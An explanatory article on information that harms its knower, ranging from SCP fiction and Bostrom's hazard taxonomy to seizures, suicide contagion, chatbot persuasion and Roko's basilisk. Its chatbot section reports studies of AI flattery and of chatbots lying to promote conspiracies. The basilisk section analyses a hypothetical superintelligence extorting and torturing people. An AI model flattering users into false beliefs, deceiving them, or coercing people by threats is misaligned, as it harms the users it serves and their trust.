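# Cognitohazards and memetic hazards: information said to harm the person who takes it in

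## Where the terms come from and what they mean

A cognitohazard is information that harms the person who takes it in. A spoiler is a mild case. Telling someone halfway through a detective novel who the murderer is ruins the suspense for that reader and harms nobody else. The plainest label for the whole class is "knower-harming information". The class ranges from spoilers and songs that stick in the head to an imagined extreme, a picture or thought that kills.

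The word "cognitohazard" comes from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project. Its contributors write horror stories for a public wiki in the form of files from a secret organisation, the Foundation, that locks away objects and creatures science cannot explain. "SCP" stands for Special Containment Procedures, the instructions in each file for containing its subject, according to the glossary on the SCP Wiki. The word then spread to LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and to the rationalist community, the loose network of people around that forum. They used it for real risks and changed its meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, had meanwhile defined a much broader academic term, "information hazard", which people often shorten to "infohazard". The SCP Wiki also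 uses "infohazard", but with a different meaning.

### Deadly texts and images in fiction

The idea is much older than the terms. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Basilisks* goes back to an 1889 Ambrose Bierce story about a story that kills its readers, and to Robert W. Chambers's *The King in Yellow* (1895), named after an invented play that harms the sanity of anyone who reads it. These texts work much like curses, and later science fiction tried to supply a mechanism. In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), scientists die of mental overload while absorbing an alien's knowledge. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), an interstellar broadcast begins as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and builds up to concepts that wipe any mind intelligent enough to follow them. Less intelligent viewers are unharmed, because the damage depends on understanding the signal and not on its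 strength.

The British science fiction writer David Langford published the short story "BLIT" in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. Its main character, Robbo, is a terrorist who uses a stencil to spray a lethal image called the Parrot on walls, wearing goggles that scramble his view of it. According to the encyclopedia article *BLIT (short story)*, the police arrest him, and he sits in a cell expecting a fine for graffiti. He finds himself picturing the distorted fragments he has seen many times, and he dies when his brain assembles the true pattern from them.

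Langford explained where this came from in an essay, *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* He had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which presents Gödel's theorem as the construction of a logical Trojan Horse that crashes the system of mathematical proof. He had also read a good deal about the failings of pattern-recognition software. Joined together, the two gave him a picture that does to a brain what a malicious file does to a computer. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

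- The eye delivers a poor image, and the brain does a huge amount of processing to make sense of it.
- That processing is a kind of computation, and a computation can have inputs it is unable to handle.
- A viewer cannot refuse to process what the eye has already taken in.
- So there might be a picture that stops the brain that decodes it.

Langford restated the mechanism in *comp.basilisk FAQ*, a spoof FAQ published in *Nature* in 1999. Its invented researcher, Berryman, treats the mind as "a formal, deterministic computational system" and appeals to a variant of Gödel's theorem to show that certain thoughts the mind is incapable of thinking will crash it. The FAQ also explains that the name "basilisk" comes from the mythical reptile whose gaze turns people to stone.

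Gödel's theorem does not support any of this. It shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, with rules a machine could check, contains statements the system can neither prove nor refute. A mathematician can write down such a statement without suffering a mental crash. Langford himself wrote that the ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility", and he hoped such images would stay fictional. A more modest idea, that any pattern-recogniser may have inputs that make it misbehave, does not depend on the theorem. Whether the human one has any that are bad enough to matter is an empirical question.

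Even so, Greg Egan, Ken MacLeod and Charles Stross later used the story's images in their own novels, referring to Langford by name. In MacLeod's *The Cassini Division*, the heroine dismisses the "Langford visual hack" as an old joke that wastes people's time whenever they act on the tiny chance that it is real.

### Cognitohazard, infohazard and memetic effect on the SCP wiki

Contributors to the SCP wiki turned a plot device into a classification. The current glossary separates three terms by how the harm reaches its victim. An earlier one, *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms*, makes slightly different distinctions.

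| Term | Current glossary | Earlier glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitohazard | Dangerous to perceive, through any sense. Being told about it has no anomalous effect. | Dangerous to sense or perceive. |
| Infohazard | Takes effect whenever someone refers to it or describes it, so it can pass by word of mouth. | Dangerous to know about. |
| Memetic effect | A concept that spreads from person to person far better than ordinary ideas do, and may have anomalous effects on anyone exposed. | A sub-class of cognitohazard that concerns the transfer of information, "like a mental virus". |

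In the wiki's sense, a painting that blinds anyone who looks at it is a cognitohazard, but a guard can safely read a report about it. If reading the report also blinds the guard, the painting is an infohazard. "Memetic" separately describes whether something causes people to pass it on, and the current glossary says an infohazard's effects may also be memetic. The earlier glossary warns writers against using "memetic" as a loose synonym for "mind-affecting", presumably because they often did.

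The glossaries record how writers usually use the terms, but nobody has to follow them. The wiki's rule for writers is "there is no canon", so each author is free to contradict any other article.

It is hard to say when the habits began. The earliest quotation in one dictionary entry, *Definition of "cognitohazard"*, comes from a file numbered SCP-2359 and is dated 29 January 2016, which shows only that the word was in use by then. The quotation also uses the word more loosely than the glossary does, since its cognitohazard affects anyone who makes "visual, auditory or informational contact" with the object.

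*SCP-9001*, a long story on the wiki, follows the glossary more strictly and has its characters argue about it. Its two researchers are Dr. Berryman and Dr. Langford, names that look like a tribute to the 1988 story "BLIT". Berryman shows colleagues part of a harmful image. When someone worries about picturing it afterwards, she reassures them that if that could hurt, "it'd be an infohazard". In the story, imagination is an imperfect simulation, and the viewer has to process the real image directly and in full. Robbo's death in "BLIT" breaks that rule, so the example that inspired the category does not fit neatly into it.

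*SCP-9001* also explains why no picture works on everybody. The Foundation's earlier images act through meaning, which the brain works out using language, memory and culture. These differ from person to person, and the best image so far has affected only 61 percent of those who saw it. Berryman proposes to target the early stages of vision instead, such as edge detection, which all sighted people share. The file describes the visual system as a function, *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *x* is the image, *f* the brain's internal processing and *y* the neural response. To build a weapon, one would look for an *x* that produces a chosen *y*. The fictional Langford objects that a brain has billions of neurons, and that fitting the trigger for one particular brain state into a small picture would be "Herculean". Berryman answers that a short equation can produce a fractal with unlimited detail, which is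 true but isn't evidence about brains. Langford's objection is stronger than the reply, but in the story Berryman's approach succeeds, except on one group of people who turn out to be immune.

Berryman lists war photography, political propaganda and pornography as "non-anomalous" cognitohazards. These examples begin to extend the word from the supernatural to ordinary life, where it is much harder to separate perceiving a thing from knowing about it.

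Another well-known file, SCP-3125, *The Escapee*, blurs the three terms. SCP-3125 is a hostile complex of ideas from outside our reality. Anyone who forms a complete mental picture of it becomes visible to it and dies, along with people who think in similar ways, usually the victim's research group and often close family. Staff can study it only inside one shielded room, and a gas in the airlock erases their memory as they leave. Outside that room, according to the file, a true written description "would constitute a lethal cognitohazard". Under the glossary this ought to be an infohazard, even though a written page is also an object people look at, because the victim dies from understanding the description and hearing it read aloud would be just as fatal. SCP-3125 also spreads between minds, so it is memetic too. If one of the wiki's best-known stories can ignore the distinction between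 cognitohazards and infohazards without confusing its readers, they probably never relied on it much.

### Bostrom's information hazard

Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy and the study of large-scale risks. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The term appeared before the 2011 paper, in a 2009 draft by Bostrom that has the same definition and was online by December of that year. A LessWrong user later posted the 2010 argument now known as Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it.

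Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He set falsehoods aside because many of the ways they hurt people are obvious, as when someone wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe. A frightening argument that turns out to be mistaken therefore falls outside his definition, even if it badly upsets readers. A picture such as the Parrot also fits the definition awkwardly, since it is unclear what it would mean for a pattern to be true.

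The other feature is breadth, since the harm can fall on anyone. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an information hazard, although reading it does not harm the reader. A burglar's knowledge of where a family keeps its money is one too. Bostrom also allowed the term to vary with the point of view, so a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is hiding. Langford's FAQ illustrates the difference between harm to the reader and harm to others. It states that two families of basilisks lie hidden in the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, but withholds their location. The images would kill anyone who saw them, whereas the coordinates would only help a reader kill other people. Bostrom's term covers the coordinates, which the SCP wiki does not need a word for.

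Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. People who cite the paper as proof that some piece of knowledge should stay secret are claiming more than he did.

### The 2020 dispute over a name

By 2020 people in and around the rationalist community were using "infohazard" in two ways. Some used it in Bostrom's sense, for instance when discussing biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Others meant only information that harms the person who knows it. On 2 February 2020 Georgia Ray, who posts on LessWrong as eukaryote, tried to separate the two in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology* (Ray, 2020). Ray kept "infohazard" for Bostrom's sense and proposed "cognitohazard" for the narrower one. Most of the examples were everyday, such as a catchy tune, or the discovery that Amazon will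 deliver a five-pound bag of sweets whenever you like. Knowing about the sweets is a danger only to people who love them, and Ray suggested "potential cognitohazard" for information shared with a crowd whose tastes are unknown.

The first version of the post used the term "memetic hazard". A commenter, MichaelA, objected that memes are units of culture, true or false, so the phrase sounds like a name for harmful ideas in general. That would make it broader than Bostrom's term, but the post needed a narrower one. MichaelA also had a personal interest in the choice, because he was about to publish on the subject for the research group Convergence Analysis and hoped to use "memetic hazard" in the broad sense. Ray agreed and switched to "cognitohazard" soon after posting.

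Will Bradshaw, another commenter who had worked on information hazards, disagreed with MichaelA. In his experience "memetic hazard" already meant harm to the knower, and several people had asked him about it in that sense. He argued that giving an established term a new meaning would leave two groups using nearly identical words, one for part of Bostrom's category and the other for something broader than that category. He compared this to the similar names of the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. He also doubted that the wide concept needed a name, since everyone knows that falsehoods can do damage.

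MichaelA was right about what the words suggest, and Bradshaw was right about how people were using them. A third commenter offered what seems the best reading, that "memetic" should describe how an idea spreads and leave open what effect it has. Anyone who thinks of the Game, a prank that Ray also mentioned, loses it and has to say so aloud, which makes everybody in earshot lose as well. The Game is therefore both knower-harming information and a memetic hazard in the strict sense, a harmful idea that makes people pass it on. A spoiler that the hearer doesn't repeat is knower-harming information but not a memetic hazard.

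Bradshaw preferred "direct information hazard", a phrase he credited to the researcher Anders Sandberg, though he admitted that it was less catchy than "memetic hazard" but more precise. Allen Liu and a co-author who goes by Writer summarised a 2020 lecture by Sandberg in a video script, *Can knowledge hurt you?*. In their account, a direct hazard harms the knower by its very nature, while spoilers and temptations belong to a separate group because they do harm only under some further condition, such as wanting to finish the book. On that reading, "direct information hazard" leaves out the most familiar examples of information that harms the knower. Liu and Writer also report Yudkowsky's term "exfohazard" for the remaining cases, where the knowledge lets someone cause harm more generally. Yudkowsky had wanted to keep "infohazard" for harm to the knower and find a new name for everything else.

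Ray borrowed "cognitohazard" believing that the SCP Foundation used it the same way in its fiction. The wiki's current glossary, however, reserves the word for things that are harmful to perceive, and calls something an infohazard if a description of it is enough to cause harm. Of the examples in the post, only the tune and Langford's fractal clearly have to be perceived. Someone who learns the end of a novel from a friend, or hears that sweets come in five-pound bags, is harmed by a description. A spoiler is therefore an infohazard by the wiki's test but a cognitohazard by the forum's. The borrowing makes more sense given stories like SCP-3125, which do not follow the glossary's distinction. The new word did not settle usage on LessWrong, and its proposer conceded in a later discussion there that it had not caught on.

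## How images, facts and stories can harm the person who takes them in

The 2011 paper in which Bostrom defined information hazards is mostly a catalogue, and he sorts its contents twice. One sorting goes by how the information gets across. It has six modes:

- A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard needs no details. The bare thought of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all that a capable developer requires.
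- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public.
- A template hazard comes from a model that people imitate, sometimes without noticing.
- A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person behind it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots, because working on it makes them look flaky too.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of telling. A vivid description can stir up feelings that a dry account of the same event leaves alone.

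Bostrom also sorts hazards by effect, under the headings of adversaries, social organisation and markets, irrationality and error, valuable states and activities, information technology, and development. Each hazard has both a mode and an effect. For example, he imagines a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid account of a famous wine. The effect is temptation and the mode is evocation. Seeing the same wine on a price list might not have tempted the reader.

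Bostrom lists the types of information that harm the person who receives them under three of his effect categories: adversaries, irrationality and error, and valuable states. He has no separate heading for this kind of harm.

| Type | What happens to the receiver | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychological | The input disturbs the brain because of how brains happen to work. | Flickering lights set off an epileptic seizure. |
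| Disappointment | Bad news causes distress. | A dying mother learns that her son has died in a faraway war. |
| Spoiler | Early disclosure ruins suspense. | Bostrom's father saves a football match for later, and his grandfather drops hints about the result. |
| Mindset | Knowledge sours a person's whole attitude. | Nietzsche warned that too much history saps the zest for life. |
| Distraction and temptation | An idea takes over attention or weakens self-control. | An advertising jingle loops in the head. |
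| Role model | The receiver picks up bad habits from an example. | An aspiring writer reads too much trash. |
| Belief-constituted value | Knowing is itself a loss, whatever it feels like. | Knowledge ruins an innocence that someone valued for its own sake. |
| Knowing too much | Other people turn on the person who knows. | Two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife, and the state later executed them. |

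Disappointment, spoiler and mindset hazards are kinds of what Bostrom calls psychological reaction hazard, in which information lowers well-being through its effect on the receiver's feelings. He uses the example of the dying mother to separate this from belief-constituted value. The news would cause her agony, which is enough for a psychological reaction hazard, but it doesn't follow that she is better off not knowing. On some theories of well-being, a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of what matters most to her, even if she is happier that way. On such theories, some knowledge could also be bad for a person without causing any distress, for instance if she had a basic preference not to know. No experiment could settle whether such knowledge harms her, because the disagreement is about what counts as harm.

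Knowing too much is an unusual case because the harm comes from other people rather than from the knowledge's effect on the mind. The doctors were in danger because a murderous government had reason to fear what they knew, and the same knowledge would have been harmless under another government. Similarly, learning of a blackmail threat hurts the target only because somebody is waiting to exploit that knowledge.

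Most of the harms in the table, such as having a story spoiled or being hurt by bad news, are too familiar to need testing. It is much less obvious that a picture can injure a viewer, that a true news report can lead to deaths, or that a conversation can distort someone's beliefs without their noticing, but researchers have measured all three effects to some extent.

### Flicker, stripes and the Pokémon broadcast

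Photosensitive epilepsy is the clearest real case of an image injuring the person who looks at it. Bostrom offers it as the factual counterpart to Medusa and the evil eye. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that people with the condition have hyperexcitable visual areas in the brain, and that a seizure begins only when a stimulus excites a critical population of neurons in the visual cortex. Each part of the visual field drives its own part of the cortex, so a flash that fills the view excites more neurons than a small one. The flashing lights on police cars rarely cause seizures, perhaps because they fill only a small part of the view.

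Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Visually sensitive seizures*, reviewed the conditions under which flashes become risky:

- The rate is between 3 and 60 flashes a second, and 15 to 20 is the worst range.
- The flashes are brighter than 20 candelas per square metre.
- They take up at least 10 to 25 percent of the visual field.

Red flashes and oscillating stripes are risky too. Some patients also react to patterns that don't flash. The first published case, from 1953, was a boy who had seizures when he gazed at striped curtains or his father's tie.

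Light, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 person in 4,000. More people, an estimated 0.3 to 8 percent of the population, show an abnormal brain response to flashing lights during an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Many of them may never meet a stimulus that gives them a seizure. Sensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19 and is more common in girls, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). The audience for a popular children's cartoon is therefore among the most vulnerable.

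On 16 December 1997 Japanese television showed an episode of *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with red and blue light, alternating about 12 times a second for a few seconds. Ambulances took 685 people to hospital, most of them children. Many had seizures, but the ambulance count alone doesn't show that all 685 were victims of epileptic seizures, as Salon's *Dangerous cartoons* (1999) described them. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 percent of the cases were first-ever seizures, so most of these viewers had no earlier seizure to alert them to the risk.

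The total number of people who felt ill is much harder to interpret. Bostrom cites mild symptoms in 5 to 10 percent of viewers. Even the lower figure is 200 times the usual estimate for photosensitive epilepsy. Children are more sensitive than adults, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Some viewers without photosensitive epilepsy may have felt discomfort from the flashes, since Fisher and colleagues note that visual stimuli can cause dizziness, eye pain and stomach upset without a seizure. Others may have reacted to what they heard about the programme afterwards.

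Broadcasters responded with rules that restrict flashes faster than three a second, flashes that cover more than a quarter of the screen, and certain moving patterns and changes of colour. The rules began in Britain and Japan, and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, spread them more widely. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after the rules came in. This before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the rules caused the fall, but a causal link is plausible because they target a known trigger. The paper also describes two children whose seizures were triggered by novelty pens with flashing red lights, which no broadcasting rule covers.

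The most recent guidance comes from an expert panel of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. In *Visually-provoked seizures*, Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) advise makers of games, films and web videos to avoid bright flashes 10 to 20 times a second, repeated colour flashes, and stripes of certain widths. Software or a trained inspector can find such passages before the audience sees them. Some countries require this screening by law or regulation, while others leave it to the producer.

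A malicious person could use flicker to trigger seizures. Bostrom mentions at least one attempt to do this to people online, apparently without much success. Still, flicker is very different from the lethal images in Langford's stories. Its effect depends on its rate, brightness, colour and area, and requires no hidden pattern or meaning. Flicker acts on early vision, the target Berryman chose in *SCP-9001*, but nearly everyone can watch it unharmed.

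### Illness and suicide after news reports

The *Pokémon* broadcast may also have harmed people who only heard about it. *Pokémon Contagion* (Radford and Bartholomew, 2001) examined reports of more than 12,000 children with symptoms and found that doctors had diagnosed photosensitive epilepsy in "a minuscule fraction" of them. Radford and Bartholomew concluded that most of the outbreak looked like epidemic hysteria, in which anxiety spreads through a group and produces real physical symptoms. On their account, a fairly small number of genuine seizures led to dramatic news coverage, which made other children ill.

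Their best evidence is the timing. Radford points out in *Cartoon Seizures* that accounts of thousands of affected pupils appeared only after the mass media had covered the story and children had been together at school. Flicker affects viewers while it is on the screen, so a wave of illness that begins after the news needs another cause. The weakness is that the diagnosis rests on the pattern of cases, without an experiment in which some children were assigned to hear the news and others were not. A child who felt sick during the programme but mentioned it only the next day would look the same as one who picked up the fear from others at school.

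If Radford and Bartholomew are right, most of these children suffered something close to a nocebo effect, a symptom caused by expecting it. In that case, a report warning of a harmful image hurt more people than the image did. At least the report's main claim, that a cartoon had caused seizures, was true, so the report would count as an information hazard under Bostrom's definition.

The data on suicide reporting are far better, and the harm is more serious. Suicides rise after some media reports of suicide, which researchers call the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. People blamed the novel for a wave of suicides among young men. Bostrom classes the effect as a role model hazard.

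In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) pooled 20 studies that compared the number of suicides in a population before and after media coverage. After reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, total suicides rose by 13 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 18 percent). That estimate came from 14 studies, half of which followed the population for 28 days or longer. When the reports included the method the celebrity had used, suicides by that method rose by 30 percent.

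General coverage of suicide had no visible effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2 percent rise in suicides, and the confidence interval included zero. This is weak evidence that such coverage is safe, because it comes from five studies with a median follow-up of one day. The category also includes very different articles, so the effects of harmful and protective ones could cancel out in the average.

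The size of the celebrity effect is open to doubt. Results varied a lot between studies, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The data also describe populations, so they cannot show that the people who died had seen the reports. An earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack found a Werther effect in only 36 percent of the findings it covered, but Stack counted each finding as either a rise or no rise, and a small study can easily miss a rise of 13 percent. Still, the larger increase in deaths by the reported method is hard to explain unless some people were responding to the coverage, because a general rise in despair after a celebrity's death would not obviously lead people to favour one method.

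Stories about suicide can also protect people. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to kill himself until others persuade him not to. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined randomised trials in which participants saw either a story about a person who had come through a suicidal crisis or comparable material on an unrelated subject. The main analysis covered six trials and 633 people who were already vulnerable. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.22 standard deviations among those who saw the hopeful story, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.39. The researchers found no clear change in willingness to seek help.

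That effect is small, was measured over at most four weeks, and was on suicidal thoughts, not deaths. Randomisation makes it stronger evidence of cause than the population studies can give. It is also evidence against treating the subject itself as the hazard, since vulnerable people who read about a suicidal crisis felt a little better on average.

In their guidelines for journalists, the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention ask editors to avoid sensational headlines about suicide, leave out the method, and not repeat suicide stories unduly. They also encourage stories about coping. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) gathered 15 studies from 11 countries in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. After a country issued guidelines, reports were about a third more likely to omit the method. It is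 still unknown whether fewer people died, because only three of the studies measured suicides.

### Chatbots and slow changes of belief

A person can also absorb a harmful belief gradually, rather than from a single image or report. Bostrom writes that long exposure to a bad role model can corrupt people even when they know the model is bad, and that "the gullible often have reason to avoid the highly persuasive". Chatbots have made that advice harder to follow. The most serious fear is that a chatbot might keep agreeing with a user's false belief over weeks of conversation, until it becomes a delusion the user can't let go of.

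Flattery is a plausible way for this harm to happen. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one persona, cites a study by Sharma and colleagues of conversations that could move users towards beliefs at odds with reality or actions at odds with their own values. Users rated these conversations more highly than ordinary helpful ones. They are therefore unlikely to be put off by such conversations, and a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings could make the problem worse. The study looked at conversations with the potential to mislead, not clinical cases, so it doesn't show how many users were harmed.

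Experiments show that chatbots can make ordinary people believe false things, at least for a while. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Belief rose substantially among participants who heard the case for the theory and fell substantially among those who heard the case against it. Those who heard the case for it also rated the chatbot more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

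A later correction reversed the damage, and the chatbot was much worse at promoting conspiracies when instructed to give only accurate information. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy had a large positive effect on these posts, while arguments for one had little effect. A memetic hazard in the strict sense has to spread, and the people the chatbot persuaded did little to spread the conspiracy in their mock posts, though such posts are only a rough guide to what people share with their friends.

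In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants started with an average confidence of 95 percent in their answers, but when an assistant argued for a wrong answer, they agreed with it 29 percent of the time. An assistant that had been unhelpful earlier was less persuasive only if participants had received feedback on how those earlier questions turned out. Without feedback, they had no good way to tell a reliable adviser from a bad one, and people outside a laboratory often don't get any.

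The effects fade, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, while expert human persuaders shifted them by 7.3 points. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was too small to detect.

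All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which something argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the more insidious case. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
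- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks with the covert persuader moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The obvious explanation is that users encountered too few arguments, since someone can have access to a chatbot for eight weeks and rarely bring up economic policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Karthik Tadepalli reached a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), finding no evidence of persuasion outside the laboratory comparable to the strong results within it.

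These experiments don't rule out the possibility that chatbots feed delusions. They measured opinions and beliefs in broad samples, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If 1 participant in 100 had moved by 3.4 standard deviations and nobody else had moved, the average shift would still have been 0.034. Similarly, photosensitive epilepsy affects 1 person in 4,000, and a random sample of 3,160 people has about a 45 percent chance of including nobody with the condition. A study of that size could easily conclude that flashing cartoons are safe. To find out whether chatbots feed delusions, researchers would have to study the people most at risk, as the trials of hopeful stories did.

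Calling an image or a fact hazardous makes little sense without saying for whom, in what amount and in what form. Existing safeguards reflect this. Broadcasters can show a flashing light if it is slow enough or small enough, and newspapers can report a famous person's suicide, preferably only once, without giving the method, and not at the top of the page.

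## Roko's basilisk, a threat said to reach only those who know of it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment in which a machine that nobody has built yet would harm only the people who had foreseen it. A LessWrong user called Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010. Yudkowsky soon deleted the post, but RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which is openly hostile to LessWrong, quotes the central paragraph and describes the rest.

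Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to make sure advanced AI would turn out well for humanity. On 22 July, Roko had written about how hard it is for altruists to give all they can to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting the people they love. In the post of 23 July, Roko suggested that they buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer would win and donate. Roko presented the threat of punishment as a further reason to donate, and the ticket as a cheap way to escape that punishment.

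### The argument in steps

Roko did not number the premises, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People will one day build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and design it to do good.
2. Delay costs lives. About 150,000 people die every day, and the machine could have saved many of them, so it has a reason to want to have existed sooner.
3. Some people alive today know this and could bring the date forward by donating more to the work.
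4. These people can predict what the machine would do, and the machine can work out how they would respond to that prediction.
5. The machine can punish them later, if necessary by building an accurate simulation of each person and making the simulation suffer. They care about what happens to the simulation.
6. The extra help that fear of punishment brings in is worth more to the machine than the punishment costs.

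The conclusion is that the machine will punish people who knew of it but did not help create it. This follows only if all six premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six a 1 in 64 chance.

Roko's argument concerned Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a hypothetical procedure for working out what humanity would want on reflection and then pursuing it. On Roko's account, people who ignored the issue would enjoy the good future, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would suffer in it. Roko admitted that this would be unjust but called it "oh-so-very utilitarian". Roko meant the argument as a criticism of the procedure, and in the comments proposed replacing it with something that could not use threats against people who were trying to help.

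### How a machine could threaten people who lived before it

The fourth premise is the strangest, and it comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. *Roko's basilisk*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, explains it with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, each player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. The same is true for someone playing against an exact copy of themselves. The copies are certain to make the same choice, so both defect and get $1 each when they could have had $10.

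Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to fix this. An agent that follows it chooses as if its choice also determined what every accurate copy or prediction of it will do, so the two copies cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter, whose book helped inspire Langford's lethal image, had a similar idea, which he called superrationality. Caspar Oesterheld has applied it to civilisations in distant parts of the universe, which might take each other's values into account without exchanging a signal. LessWrong users call this arrangement acausal trade, and they call the version with threats acausal blackmail or acausal extortion.

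The Alignment Forum page illustrates the blackmail with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has read the source code of Bob, who does not exist yet. The code will make Bob do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob has never contacted her.

This works only because Alice has read the code. If she had never heard of Bob, nothing he did later could have affected her choice, so punishing her would serve no purpose. A blackmail letter that gets lost in the post fails for the same reason. If Roko was right, learning the argument puts a person in danger.

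### An illustration with invented numbers

Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot make them help sooner. A policy of punishment can benefit the machine only if people foresaw it and reacted to it.

Suppose that one person's help is worth 10 units to the machine and that each punishment costs it 1 unit. Of the people who know about the threat, a share *p* give in and help, and the machine punishes the rest. For each person who knows, the policy gains

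10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/11, about 9 percent. If everyone ignores the threat, the machine loses 1 unit per person.

The numbers are made up, and the threshold depends on them. If the machine gains *V* from help and loses *c* by carrying out a punishment, then *p* has to exceed *c*/(*V* + *c*). A machine with enormous resources might lose very little by punishing people and gain a great deal from an early start, which would push the threshold close to zero. So it isn't enough to object that torturing people would use up resources.

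Bluffing is a much bigger problem for the argument. The machine benefits when people believe in the punishment, and it saves resources by never carrying the punishment out. The table compares punishing with bluffing, assuming that people in the past could not tell which the machine would do.

| Share who give in | Gain if the machine punishes the rest | Gain if it only bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
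| 1/11 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20 percent | 1.2 | 2 |
| 50 percent | 4.5 | 5 |

Bluffing is the better policy for the machine in every row, and making help more valuable doesn't change that, because the machine receives the same help under both policies. Real punishment is better only if people can distinguish a machine that would carry out its threat from one that wouldn't, and give in more often to the first. If a bluffer would persuade 20 percent of people, a sincere punisher would need to persuade more than 27 percent to do better.

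### Whether anyone could be a target

Yudkowsky made the point about bluffing on Reddit in 2014. To tell a machine that would carry out the threat from one that was bluffing, a human would need detailed knowledge of how a superintelligence that nobody has designed will make its decisions. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an FAQ, the LessWrong moderator Raemon guesses that it would take at least a planet-sized brain. One commenter there asked why torture wouldn't still be worthwhile for the machine if it made cooperation slightly more likely. But cooperation becomes more likely because a human believes that torture will follow, and that belief would be much the same whether or not the machine was bluffing.

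I find no comparable barrier between two advanced AIs that can inspect each other.

Another commenter on the FAQ agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably fails, but worried about what might happen between AIs once they exist.

People can also refuse to give in. In a discussion of other kinds of threat, Yudkowsky describes a game in which two players split $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand then earns a little under $5 on average, which is no better than asking for a fair half. Similarly, not everyone would have to refuse the basilisk. With the numbers above, the threat would not be worthwhile if fewer than 1 person in 11 gave in.

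Refusing to give in to blackmail is a sensible policy, but it hasn't been proved correct. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat, and according to the Alignment Forum page, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nobody has shown that timeless decision theory gives in to blackmail, either.

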